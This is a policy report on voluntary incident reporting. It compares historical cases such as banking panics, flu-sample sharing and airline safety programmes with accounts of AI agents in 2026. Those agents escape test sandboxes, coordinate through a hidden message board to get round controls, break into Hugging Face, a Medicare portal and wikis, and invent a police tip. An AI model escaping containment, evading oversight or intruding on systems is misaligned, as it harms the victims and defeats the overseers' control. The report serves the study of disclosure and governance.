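*How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (Gorton and Tallman, 2016) examines the association's response to five panics between 1873 and 1907, before the United States had a central bank. State law and the association's own rules normally required each member to publish basic financial figures every week. In all five panics, the association stopped publishing figures for individual banks and released only the total for all members. In 1873 it withheld the individual figures from 22 September to 8 December.

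The public got less information, but the association kept collecting it. It could examine a member's books and demand more security from a bank that looked weak. Over the five panics it carried out 13 special examinations, five of them at banks that weren't members. It usually told the public only that a bank was sound.

It also lent to members that were short of cash. A bank handed over assets as security and received "loan certificates" worth up to 75 per cent of the assets' value, which it could use instead of cash to settle with other members. If the bank didn't repay, the surviving members shared the loss. The association tried to keep borrowers' names secret. Its president said in 1908 that it had issued $260 million of certificates on nine occasions and hadn't lost a dollar.

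Under these arrangements, a member bank that admitted a shortage got immediate help and, if the shortage stayed secret, avoided a run by depositors. Hiding the shortage was risky because examiners might find it. Leaving the association would have revealed to everyone that the bank was in trouble. When Chemical National refused to accept the certificates, the association suspended it for three months.

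The contribution of secrecy is less clear. In May 1884, the Metropolitan National Bank couldn't meet its payments. Examiners judged its assets good enough to justify a loan, and it reopened the next day. The association withheld individual banks' figures for only a week. When they reappeared on 7 June, Metropolitan's net deposits had fallen from $8.42 million to $1.44 million in four weeks. Depositors had evidently left without needing the figures, but the panic didn't spread. A federal banking regulator gave much of the credit to the speed of the loans, according to Yale's New Bagehot Project, a study of past financial rescues. In 1890 the names of borrowing banks came out, yet that was the smallest of the panics and only one member failed. The speed of the loans may therefore have mattered more than keeping the borrowers' names secret.

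The members may also have been less united than they looked. *Close but Not a Central Bank*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper on loans to individual banks, concluded that the members probably didn't take a common approach. And in the three worst panics, New York's banks still stopped paying out cash on demand.

The association's secrecy harmed the public. In November 1881, when there was no panic, it announced that Tradesmen's National Bank was "entirely sound". Five days later, its private minutes recorded a warning to the bank's officers that disaster would follow unless they changed how they ran the bank. An AI hub funded by its members could be similarly tempted to reassure the public about a developer it was criticising in private.

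It was also slow to help institutions outside its membership. In October 1907 it refused to aid the Knickerbocker Trust, which was not a member, and runs on other trust companies followed. Gorton and Tallman note that two historians of the panics consider the refusal a serious mistake.

Banks in both New York and London feared how the public would interpret their individual figures. London kept publishing those figures and barely checked them, while New York withheld them and sent in examiners. New York is the best evidence among the seven cases that a hub can get candid information in a crisis, although its hub had powers that no AI network has. Its members also stood to lose money if another member failed, whereas an AI developer might gain customers if a competitor failed.

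### Indonesia's flu samples

A member may also withhold information because it objects to who will profit. In the mid-2000s, governments sent samples of dangerous flu viruses to a network of laboratories run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories used them to track how the viruses were changing and to help develop vaccines. The network's rules, quoted in CIDRAP's *System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged*, barred laboratories from selling the samples or imposing conditions that would slow sharing.

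In early 2007, Indonesia, the country worst affected by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization. It pursued a deal with a pharmaceutical company that would use the samples to develop a vaccine for Indonesia, as Fidler (2007) reported in *Indonesia's Decision to Withhold Influenza Virus Samples from the World Health Organization*. According to Irwin, who studied the dispute, the government feared that companies in rich countries would use its samples to make vaccines and sell them back at prices it couldn't afford. It also worried that foreign scientists would patent products based on the samples.

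In terms of the participation model, Indonesia thought it gained too little from membership, and the threat of exclusion doesn't work on a member that thinks this. The danger of a pandemic also gave Indonesia more bargaining power, because other countries badly needed its samples. The predictions in the previous section covered only members that withhold reports to protect themselves, but a member can also withhold something valuable to get better terms.

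In May 2007, after five months of not sharing H5N1 samples, Indonesia agreed to resume. By early August it had sent only three specimens, according to WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples* (2007). Samples that reached a laboratory in Japan in May were unusable because they contained fragments of virus but no live virus. This may have been a storage or transport problem rather than a deliberate choice. Either way, a hub that only counted deliveries would have recorded that sharing had resumed.

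Indonesia then withheld samples again until February 2008. A WHO meeting in November 2007 failed to settle the dispute. Sedyaningsih, Isfandari and colleagues gave Indonesia's side in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008). They still considered it progress that the meeting's participants acknowledged a "breakdown of trust", according to CIDRAP's *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses*.

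It isn't clear what ended the second boycott. WHO members had just reaffirmed that developing countries should share in the benefits, but Clinica's *Indonesia shares flu virus samples as crisis persists* cites a newspaper report that Indonesia's president acted because his health minister had accused the United States of misusing samples. WHO members reached a lasting settlement only in 2011, when they adopted a framework that asks companies using the network to contribute money, vaccines or other supplies.

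An AI network could have a similar dispute with the organisations that agents break into. These organisations may hold the best logs of an incident but have little reason to share them if only developers receive the resulting warnings.

### Omicron and the travel bans

South Africa faced travel bans after it quickly reported a worrying new variant of the COVID-19 virus. Its scientists announced the variant, later named Omicron, on 24 November 2021. Britain stopped flights from South Africa within hours of the scientists sharing their findings, according to The Economist's *The Omicron variant and travel bans are hurting southern Africa* (2021). Within days it had put ten African countries on its travel "red list", according to Global Voices' *Colonial prejudices and vaccine nationalism drive COVID-19 African travel bans* (2021), and the European Commission had proposed similar restrictions.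 The WHO had advised against travel bans in these circumstances.

Devex's *Will whoever identifies the next COVID-19 variant be punished for it?* points out that the bans covered both the country that reported the variant and neighbouring countries where nobody had yet detected it, so a government thinking of reporting the next one might come under pressure from its neighbours as well as its own tourism industry. The bans also interfered with the response. The South African team tracking Omicron relied on imported chemicals, and Bhekisisa, a South African health news outlet, reported that the loss of flights cut off the team's supply within two days.

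South Africa was probably not the only country with the variant. On 30 November the Netherlands announced that it had found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa announced the variant (The Hindu). South Africa's foreign ministry pointed out that other countries had detected new variants in people with no recent links to southern Africa, and said the travel bans were like punishing South Africa for its advanced genetic sequencing (Common Dreams, *Africans Should Be Applauded, Not Punished, Say Advocates Amid Omicron Travel Ban*, 2021). Similarly, a developer that reports a flaw might lose customers to a competitor that has the same flaw but hasn't found it.

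The case is good evidence that reporting can harm those who report, but it doesn't show that reporting then declined. Many commentators warned that governments would keep quiet next time, but no study seems to have measured a decline. South African scientists later announced two more forms of Omicron in April 2022. They may have reported out of professional commitment, or because other countries would soon have found the variants anyway. International health rules also require governments to notify the WHO of events like this, so the announcement wasn't purely voluntary, although the scientists shared more than the rules required.

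### The airline reporting programmes

Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs) let employees of a US airline report their mistakes to a committee of representatives from the airline, the union and the FAA. The committee normally responds with training or other corrective action instead of punishment. American Airlines and its pilots started the first ASAP in 1994.

Pilots' voluntary reporting programmes lapsed at Delta in 2006 and at American, Comair and US Airways in late 2008. AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) traces the disputes to whether an airline could penalise a pilot who had admitted a mistake in a report. At American, the pilots' union accused the company of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent errors, according to NBC DFW. All the airlines and unions said they supported the programmes.

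Under a rule left over from their experimental days, the programmes expired every two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew them. Any one of the three could stop the reporting by refusing to sign, and a renewal could easily get caught up in another dispute. American Airlines' programme ended during contract negotiations (Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008)).

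William Voss, who ran the Flight Safety Foundation, wanted to abolish the renewal rule because it made the programmes too fragile. Rory Kay, safety chairman of the largest pilots' union, disagreed, arguing that the programmes depend on trust, which new managers and union leaders need to rebuild. A regular review gives members a chance to fix unfair terms, but that doesn't mean reporting should stop while they argue.

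Pilots also had reason to worry about the courts. After a Comair jet crashed in Kentucky in August 2006, killing 49 people, a federal judge upheld an order to release reports from the airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), reasoning that Congress could have protected them but never had. The Flight Safety Foundation and others, who were campaigning for legal protection at the time, estimated that about 98 per cent of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. The figure seems to be a guess. The programmes that lapsed did so over discipline by airlines, so the court ruling was at most part of the reason.

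Delta and its pilots agreed a revised programme in January 2009, after more than two years without one. Comair and American also reached new agreements with their pilots (BioSpace's *Comair Reinstates Safety Program*; FlightGlobal). Appeals from the FAA and the accident investigators at the NTSB may have helped, but the agreement at American included the protections pilots had wanted. Comair's mechanics, however, withdrew from their own programme in August 2010 because their union no longer trusted how it was run (AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program*, 2010).

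These were labour disputes rather than safety emergencies, although Delta was in bankruptcy when its programme lapsed. They were also exceptions, since airlines and repair companies had nearly 170 such programmes at the end of 2008. Pilots who lost their programme could still report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which no airline or union can shut down.

### Hospitals in the first months of COVID-19

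Hospital reporting is a test of what happens when the people who write reports get much busier. The raw number of reports is a poor guide because hospitals cancelled routine treatment in spring 2020, so they had fewer patients who could be harmed.

At Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals, staff filed fewer incident reports than the yearly average in each of the eight weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived. In six of those weeks, the drop was far larger than ordinary variation would explain. *Impact of New Clinical Policies during the COVID-19 Pandemic on Clinical Incidents* compares these figures with those of another British teaching hospital. Reports fell there too, but the change was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for patient activity.

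A cancer clinic in Wisconsin provides clearer evidence of a fall. Jacqmin and Crosby (2022), in *The impact of COVID‐19 on a high‐volume incident learning system*, compared reports about radiotherapy in the 18 months before and after mid-March 2020:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 832 | 601 | −28% |
| Planning tasks (calculated from the other two rows) | about 4,330 | about 4,090 | −6% |
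| Reports per 1,000 tasks | 192 | 147 | −23% |

The clinic did nearly as much work as before, so a lack of patients explains only a small part of the decline. The staff might have made fewer mistakes, but there is no obvious reason why a pandemic would make radiotherapy planning safer.

Staff may have kept reporting the incidents that seemed most important. *What Has Been the Impact of Covid-19 on Safety Culture?*, a study of a large city hospital trust, found that the overall reporting rate fell significantly, but the number of reports involving harm to a patient did not. The study suggests that staff may have had less time, thought reporting mattered less, or had fewer incidents to report. If they were saving time by skipping minor incidents, the missing reports would mainly have been of near misses.

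In a Dutch organisation that cares for people with intellectual disabilities, incident reports fell by roughly 15 per cent at the start of the pandemic and then rose again (*Impact of the initial response to COVID‐19 on long‐term care*). Overworked staff may have fallen behind on their paperwork and caught up later. But the residents' lives also changed a great deal, so the number of actual incidents may have fallen and risen too.

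After adjustment for workload, reporting fell clearly at one clinic and did not change significantly at one hospital, which modestly supports the prediction about staff time. None of these studies measured how many incidents went unreported. That would have required reviewers to search patients' records, as they did in the American studies of normal times.

### FireEye and SolarWinds

In late 2020, the American security company FireEye noticed that somebody had registered an unfamiliar device to log in to one of its Duo accounts. FireEye had been hacked. Just before Thanksgiving, its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, went to the National Security Agency to explain what the company had found, according to Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021).

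FireEye announced on 8 December that attackers, probably working for a government, had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences. It filed the news with the stock market regulator under "Other Events", a heading for information that companies aren't specifically required to file (Board Cybersecurity, 2020). Its shares fell by as much as 9.8 per cent (Sebenius, 2020).

On 13 December, news broke that the attackers had got in through software made by SolarWinds. They had used it to break into nine US government agencies and about 100 companies, and the government had not noticed before FireEye did (The Washington Times (2021)). FireEye's report therefore helped many others, although it obviously harmed FireEye.

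FireEye also had unusually good reasons to disclose its breach. The attackers could have used the stolen tools against its customers, who might then have traced the tools back to FireEye. The NSA was able to help. FireEye investigated other companies' breaches for a living, so being caught hiding its own would have been disastrous. Above all, it could truthfully say it was the victim of a sophisticated attacker, which a developer can't say when its own agent has broken into somebody else's system.

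The other victims' behaviour is less encouraging. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that "silence reigns" when companies are hacked, according to The Hill's *Microsoft, FireEye push for breach reporting rules after SolarWinds hack*. Some of the 100 companies may have noticed something and kept quiet, though most of them probably didn't know about the breach. FireEye had just given the best recent demonstration of voluntary disclosure, but it joined Microsoft in asking Congress to make reporting compulsory rather than rely on other companies to volunteer.

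### Comparing the cases

The LIBOR case supports the predictions most strongly, because Barclays' own records show managers lowering its figures out of fear for its reputation. The FireEye and Clearing House cases support the prediction that members will report when they can expect help or are likely to be found out. The Omicron case is more a warning about incentives than evidence of a decline in reporting. None of the seven cases tests whether a product launch or a share sale delays reports, which may matter a lot for AI developers.

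Appeals to duty seem to have achieved little by themselves. The WHO publicly criticised Indonesia, and American safety officials urged airlines to restore their programmes, but lasting agreements came when those who had stopped sharing got better terms.

| Case | Fully voluntary? | Main mechanism | Outcome | What restored reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBOR, 2007–2009 | No. Banks chose to join, but then had to submit figures | An honest figure looked like distress | At least two banks understated their costs | Nothing during the crisis; regulation and delayed publication came later |
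| New York Clearing House, 1873–1907 | No. Law and membership rules required weekly figures | Examinations, emergency loans and secrecy | The hub stayed informed while the public got only totals | Publication resumed after each panic |
| H5N1 samples, 2007–2008 | Yes, according to Indonesia | Others stood to profit from the samples | Two periods of withholding | Unclear in 2008; a benefit-sharing agreement in 2011 |
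| Omicron, 2021 | Partly. International rules required notification | Travel bans punished the countries that reported | Prompt reporting, with no measured decline afterwards | Reporting hadn't stopped |
| Airline programmes, 2006–2009 | Yes | Pilots feared discipline | Four pilots' programmes lapsed | New agreements between airlines and unions |
| Hospitals in COVID-19 | Partly. Employers generally expect staff to report | Probably lack of time | A clear fall at one clinic and none at one hospital, after adjustment | Unclear; reports in Dutch long-term care recovered |
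| FireEye, 2020 | Largely | An outside attacker, and a high risk of discovery | Disclosure that exposed a much wider attack | Reporting hadn't stopped |

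## How AI developers reported the incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. By October, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each acknowledged that their models had entered outside organisations' systems without permission, and more of OpenAI's cases had become public.

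Only the Hugging Face attack was clearly an emergency for the developer concerned. Most of the other incidents did little damage, but they became known while attorneys general and governments were already demanding explanations, so a report could seriously harm a developer.

The table covers the best-documented cases. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report, and most of the others come from press accounts and statements by those affected.

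| Event | Detection by the developer | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July, after warning signs from late May | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face's post and an internal alert |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations during tests | Late July | Unclear | 30 July, by Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure |
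| An Anthropic model breaks into a fourth organisation, January | August | Unclear | September, by Anthropic | Collecting records for an outside investigator |
| A Meta model breaks into a real company during a test | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August, by Meta | Unclear, but it followed Anthropic's disclosure by six days |
| A Google model enters three companies' systems, May | Unclear | Unclear | September, by Google | A press report |
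| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, earlier in 2026 | Weeks before disclosure, according to employees | Unclear | Early September, by OpenAI | A press report |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June (US time) | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September, by Australia's prime minister | OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack |
| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip, 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October, by the police and Anthropic | Anthropic's review, begun in July |

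### What OpenAI knew before the attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking skill on machines that should have had no internet access. They broke out and looked for the answers on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to anticipate the Hugging Face break-in, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal server, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the server, and the next day OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker. The tests resumed on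 7 July, and by 11 July agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the attack ended, attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent system but didn't say whose. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

On 20 July, OpenAI realised that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. An alert the day before had led responders to files the agents had collected, including passwords and keys for Hugging Face. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials, it learned that two had already been replaced because an attacker had stolen them. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI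 discovered its role by trying to help Hugging Face.

OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after. By 28 July it was also notifying the owners of other services on which its agents had used people's leaked passwords, according to updates that OpenAI (2026) added to its original post. In that post, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but the post didn't mention the signs that staff had seen since May. OpenAI gave a fuller account of events inside the company in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, which Willison used to build his timeline. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August described the earlier signs in detail.

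OpenAI reported quickly once it understood what had happened, but that understanding came 55 days after the first sign. Although people at OpenAI had noticed signs of the problem earlier, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents hadn't grasped what the agents' messages meant. If a hub had asked when the incident was detected, OpenAI could have truthfully answered 26 May, 27 June, 5 July or 20 July. A report form should therefore ask separately when anyone first saw a sign of the problem and when somebody recognised it.

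A hub might have shortened the delay by comparing information from both companies. OpenAI had known since 5 July that agents had broken into its server, and Hugging Face had that server's name in its records. But the hub might not have made the match, because a short first report from OpenAI would probably have left out the server's name.

### Slow to notice or slow to tell

The Australian case is a clearer example of slow reporting. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

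The agent broke into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI emailed the agency that runs it on 10 September, 83 days later. Press accounts give the delay as 84 days because they count from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. On 23 November, at a senator's request, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, which make it possible to divide the delay between detection and reporting. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so OpenAI took at most 54 days to detect the break-in and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia.

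The 54 days are fairly easy to excuse, since OpenAI found the incident by going back over what it described as billions of agent runs. The 29 days are much harder to defend. OpenAI said it had spent them "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, but it could have sent a two-line warning first. Under the four-business-day limit in the draft rules for SAFE, the proposed exchange, OpenAI would have told a hub by 18 August. Meanwhile, anyone else could still have found the weakness the agent had used. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, more than a month after OpenAI had recorded the incident.

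The government lost some time too. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. Staff did not confirm the flaw until 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it only on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the choice of mailbox unacceptable.

OpenAI used a mailbox that would have been a normal choice for a researcher reporting a flaw in somebody else's website, and it wrote its email as such a researcher would. OpenAI told the agency that "An OpenAI model identified a way to make the server carry out instructions". The email also listed the files the model had read, so it didn't hide what happened. But it presented an own-failure report as threat information, and the agency first handled it as a possible vulnerability and rated the impact "low". The report would probably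 have reached the minister sooner if the subject line had said that OpenAI's agent had broken into the portal.

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police while it was making up example tasks on random web pages and carrying them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, it invented a sighting near the scene. Anthropic took 72 days to notice and nine more to tell the police, and the public learned of it two days after that.

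The order in which Anthropic searched partly explains the 72 days. According to an extract from its October report in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), the company began with security tests, then looked elsewhere for incidents of similar severity, and only then turned to milder cases. That order was sensible, but the nine days are harder to explain, although the delay didn't leave anyone exposed because Anthropic had already shut down the process responsible. It told the police, the State Department and the White House within about three days of each other, which suggests that it held back the notices until it had finished with the whole batch.

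A developer can't report an incident it hasn't found, so late detection is usually weak evidence that it was unwilling to report. But a company chooses how hard to look, so it is sometimes to blame for detecting an incident late. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have searched its old records on this scale until the attack on Hugging Face gave it a reason to.

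### One disclosure led to others

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three break-ins and disclosed them nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure and encourages other laboratories to carry out similar reviews.

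Anthropic's search, prompted by OpenAI's post, is the best evidence from 2026 that hearing about a competitor's failure helps developers find their own. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. A spot check would probably have missed all three, and without the post Anthropic would have had less reason to search every run.

Meta disclosed its case six days after Anthropic. Meta had told a model to hack a fictitious company in a test, and the model broke into a real company whose website had the same name. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta said that Irregular, a contractor helping to run the tests, had wrongly left the model with internet access, and Anthropic said its own three cases involved the same misconfiguration by Irregular.

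It isn't clear whether Anthropic's post led Meta to discover its incident or whether Irregular had already told both clients. Irregular was in the best position to warn everyone, since it knew how it had set up the tests and who had ordered them. A network that admits only developers would exclude companies like Irregular. Irregular said it had fixed the problems and was developing new standards for running such tests safely.

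OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during its review after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Anthropic found the false tip and the stray visa applications in its wider search. So the Hugging Face attack led, directly or indirectly, to the discovery of most of the incidents in the table.

### Did developers warn each other privately?

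OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has a confidential exchange for members to warn one another. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the exchange carried useful warnings about these incidents.

The public dates weakly suggest that OpenAI did not send Anthropic a clear private warning in early July. Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure prompted its review, and it would presumably have started searching in early July if it had been clearly warned then. But Anthropic might not have felt free to mention a private warning, or it may have received one too vague to act on.

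By the time OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a private warning would have reached competitors only a day before the public post. A warning on 5 July could have made more difference. OpenAI knew then that agents in a hacking test had taken over the server they used to install software. It could have sent the Forum's members one sentence suggesting that they check whether their own agents had done the same, and they would have had it 16 days before the public post.

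OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw within a day. Security teams routinely report flaws to vendors, and doing so requires them to admit very little. It would have been more useful for competitors to know that OpenAI's agents were cooperating to get round its controls. OpenAI's own leaders hadn't understood that yet, so even a willing member of a reporting network couldn't have sent that warning.

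The Forum could settle some of this by publishing, without naming anyone, how many warnings members sent between May and September about agents escaping from tests, and the date of the first one.

### The outside investigations

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what its agents had done. Fortune (2026) reported that their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, and focused on how the agents used a hidden message board to work together. No known law required OpenAI to involve them.

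However, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the break-in, but not the warning signs in May and June, the discovery of the damaged server on 5 July, or OpenAI's response on 19 and 20 July. The investigators could therefore examine the agents' conduct much better than the company's. OpenAI described the earlier signs itself, prominently enough that Axios put them in the headline of *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the investigators weren't asked to check that account, for example by finding out why the staff on call on 27 June thought the test could continue.

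OpenAI's lawyers were involved as well. Its report lists the security company CrowdStrike among the experts it retained to assist outside counsel. Schwarcz and colleagues found the same arrangement in ordinary data breaches, where it often meant that nobody wrote a report. OpenAI did publish a long report, which explains the technical causes in detail. The report says much less about why people made the decisions they did, which is the part a lawyer would worry about most. OpenAI says it is reviewing those decision-making processes separately.

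Anthropic gave METR broader terms. In its September report, Anthropic says that METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees may share confidential information with METR. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

The investigation proved useful before METR had reported anything, because preparing for it made Anthropic look more carefully. Anthropic's first scan had missed a batch of transcripts, which the company found in August while compiling material for METR. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the batch included the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Peer inspections at nuclear plants are supposed to prompt the same kind of care.

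Both companies chose their own investigator and agreed on the terms, and either could have declined an investigation. To get the same benefit from every member, a hub would have to require the visits in its rules and specify which dates the visitors may ask about.

### How much did developers volunteer?

On a generous reading, developers disclosed a great deal in 2026 that no law required. California officials, for instance, said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

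The false tip is the best single piece of evidence for this reading. The police spam filter had caught it, so no detective ever saw it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the model had left the name and contact fields blank. The police would almost certainly never have connected the tip with Anthropic. Reporting it brought Anthropic bad publicity, which was all the company could have expected.

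A harsher reading is that outsiders forced developers to admit what they would rather have kept quiet. The German wiki is the strongest case. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters published a story about it, and that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers then traced OpenAI's agents to 12 more websites. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, which the agents had edited close to 30 times between May and July. Another was a Vanderbilt University page that publicly displayed one user's access key because the agents' requests had ended up in a public log.

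Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that its Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a security test in May (*ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, from the Ukrainian news site bzh.life). The outside research laboratory Transluce recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website, presumably by agents linked to OpenAI (*ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, from The Insider).

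Who announced an incident first is a misleading measure of how developers reported it. Outsiders announced four of the eight cases in the table before the developer did, developers announced three first, and the police and Anthropic announced the remaining one on the same day. But Australia's prime minister could announce the Medicare break-in only because OpenAI had told his government about it. And OpenAI couldn't have announced the attack on Hugging Face before Hugging Face did, because OpenAI didn't yet know it was responsible.

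Those affected may also want a developer to keep quiet. In the released emails, Australian officials worried that OpenAI would publish before they were ready, and the agency's head of security planned to ask OpenAI to say nothing in public unless both sides agreed. Anthropic left organisations' names out of its October report, at the request of some of them. When a developer told the victim is therefore a better test of its willingness to report than when the public found out.

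By that test, the wiki is the only case in the table in which a developer clearly knew and kept quiet until the press found out. Google's case may be a second, depending on when it detected the break-ins. In the Medicare case, OpenAI did tell the agency, though after a serious delay. This is a better record than the harsher reading suggests, but the table can't include incidents that developers hid successfully. Outside researchers found a dozen more affected websites within days of the wiki story, which suggests that there were others to find.

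### Comparing the record with the predictions

Developers had less incentive to report incidents after 21 July. Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company that they intended to take "decisive action". Fifteen states joined the letter, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A non-profit sued OpenAI over the attack. Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether OpenAI had committed a crime.

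The sharpest reaction came from the White House on 9 October, the day Anthropic told it about the false tip, the visa applications and other incidents. In a response published by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, the Super Intelligence Force described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It told all AI companies that notification "is not optional" and that it wouldn't tolerate delays, but didn't say what the penalty would be. Anthropic had found these incidents itself, and most had done almost no damage.

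If reporting weakens as it becomes riskier, one would expect developers to have reported more slowly or disclosed less after July. OpenAI's record is consistent with this. It told Hugging Face within a day of finding out in July, but took at least 29 days in August and September to tell Australia about the Medicare case. But two cases can't establish the cause, and other factors could also explain the difference. Hugging Face was dealing with a major break-in and already had half the evidence, while the Medicare case was minor and OpenAI's reviewers were working through an enormous number of runs.

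Anthropic's record doesn't fit the general prediction that reporting would weaken under pressure. It disclosed serious break-ins in July, another in September and a collection of minor incidents in October, when legal and political pressure was higher than ever. The prediction allowed for reporting to hold up if outsiders were likely to find out, and METR's access to Anthropic's transcripts may have made that more likely. Anthropic also presents itself as the careful developer, so it had more to lose than most if somebody else revealed an incident. Neither explanation fully accounts for Anthropic telling the police about a tip sitting in a spam folder. It probably did so partly because it sincerely believed the police ought to know.

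The disclosures in late July and early August match the prediction that developers who share a mistake will stay silent until somebody reveals it, and then several will admit it close together. Anthropic seems to have learned from OpenAI's admission where to look, but Meta and Google may have been waiting until it was safer to admit what they knew.

Launches and share sales were also expected to delay reports. None of the earlier emergencies tested this, and the AI incidents test it only weakly. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack still described Astra as the company's next model on 26 August, which means OpenAI held back the Medicare finding during the run-up to a major release. But a company determined to hide bad news before a launch would probably not have published a 37-page report on the attack that week. Anthropic published its October report in the same month that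 it filed to sell shares to the public. It may have wanted the bad news out before investors bought, which would make a share sale a reason to report early.

The prediction that explanations would be incomplete did poorly in the most prominent case, because OpenAI explained the technical causes of the Hugging Face attack at length. Most other disclosures seem to have explained much less, since only about a quarter of those in the ledger gave a full root cause. No comparable figure exists for a calmer year, so it is unclear whether the emergency made explanations worse.

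Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from public statements, the press and the organisations affected, so no one can test whether members' confidential reports held up less well than their blog posts. The public posts did serve some of the purpose of a network, since one of them prompted Anthropic to check its records within days. But they reached competitors only after OpenAI had finished working out what had happened, and a network would have been most useful in the weeks before that.

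## Preparing a network for an emergency

Members should agree on emergency rules before an emergency, when none of them knows who will have the next serious failure. A member that already has something to hide will argue for a higher reporting threshold and a longer deadline. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that the field's current norms will be hard to revise once a major incident forces people to decide under pressure.

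A new network could adopt the measures below in roughly the order given. The first few require little more than meetings, while the later ones require money and outside staff.

### Duties, deadlines and the officer who reports

The agreement should start by requiring members to send the others at least a one-line warning of what to check when a full report seems too risky. Suppose a member would lose 6 by sending the full report and 0.5 by sending the warning. In the participation model, the member would send the warning even in a long emergency, when the limit on this loss falls to 0.58.

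When the deadline starts also matters. SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company could argue that it hadn't discovered anything until it finished investigating, and a company with an upcoming launch has a good reason to investigate slowly. New York's RAISE Act starts its 72-hour deadline no later than when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. A network should copy New York's rule, under which OpenAI could not have spent at least 29 days checking the facts of the Medicare break-in before telling anyone.

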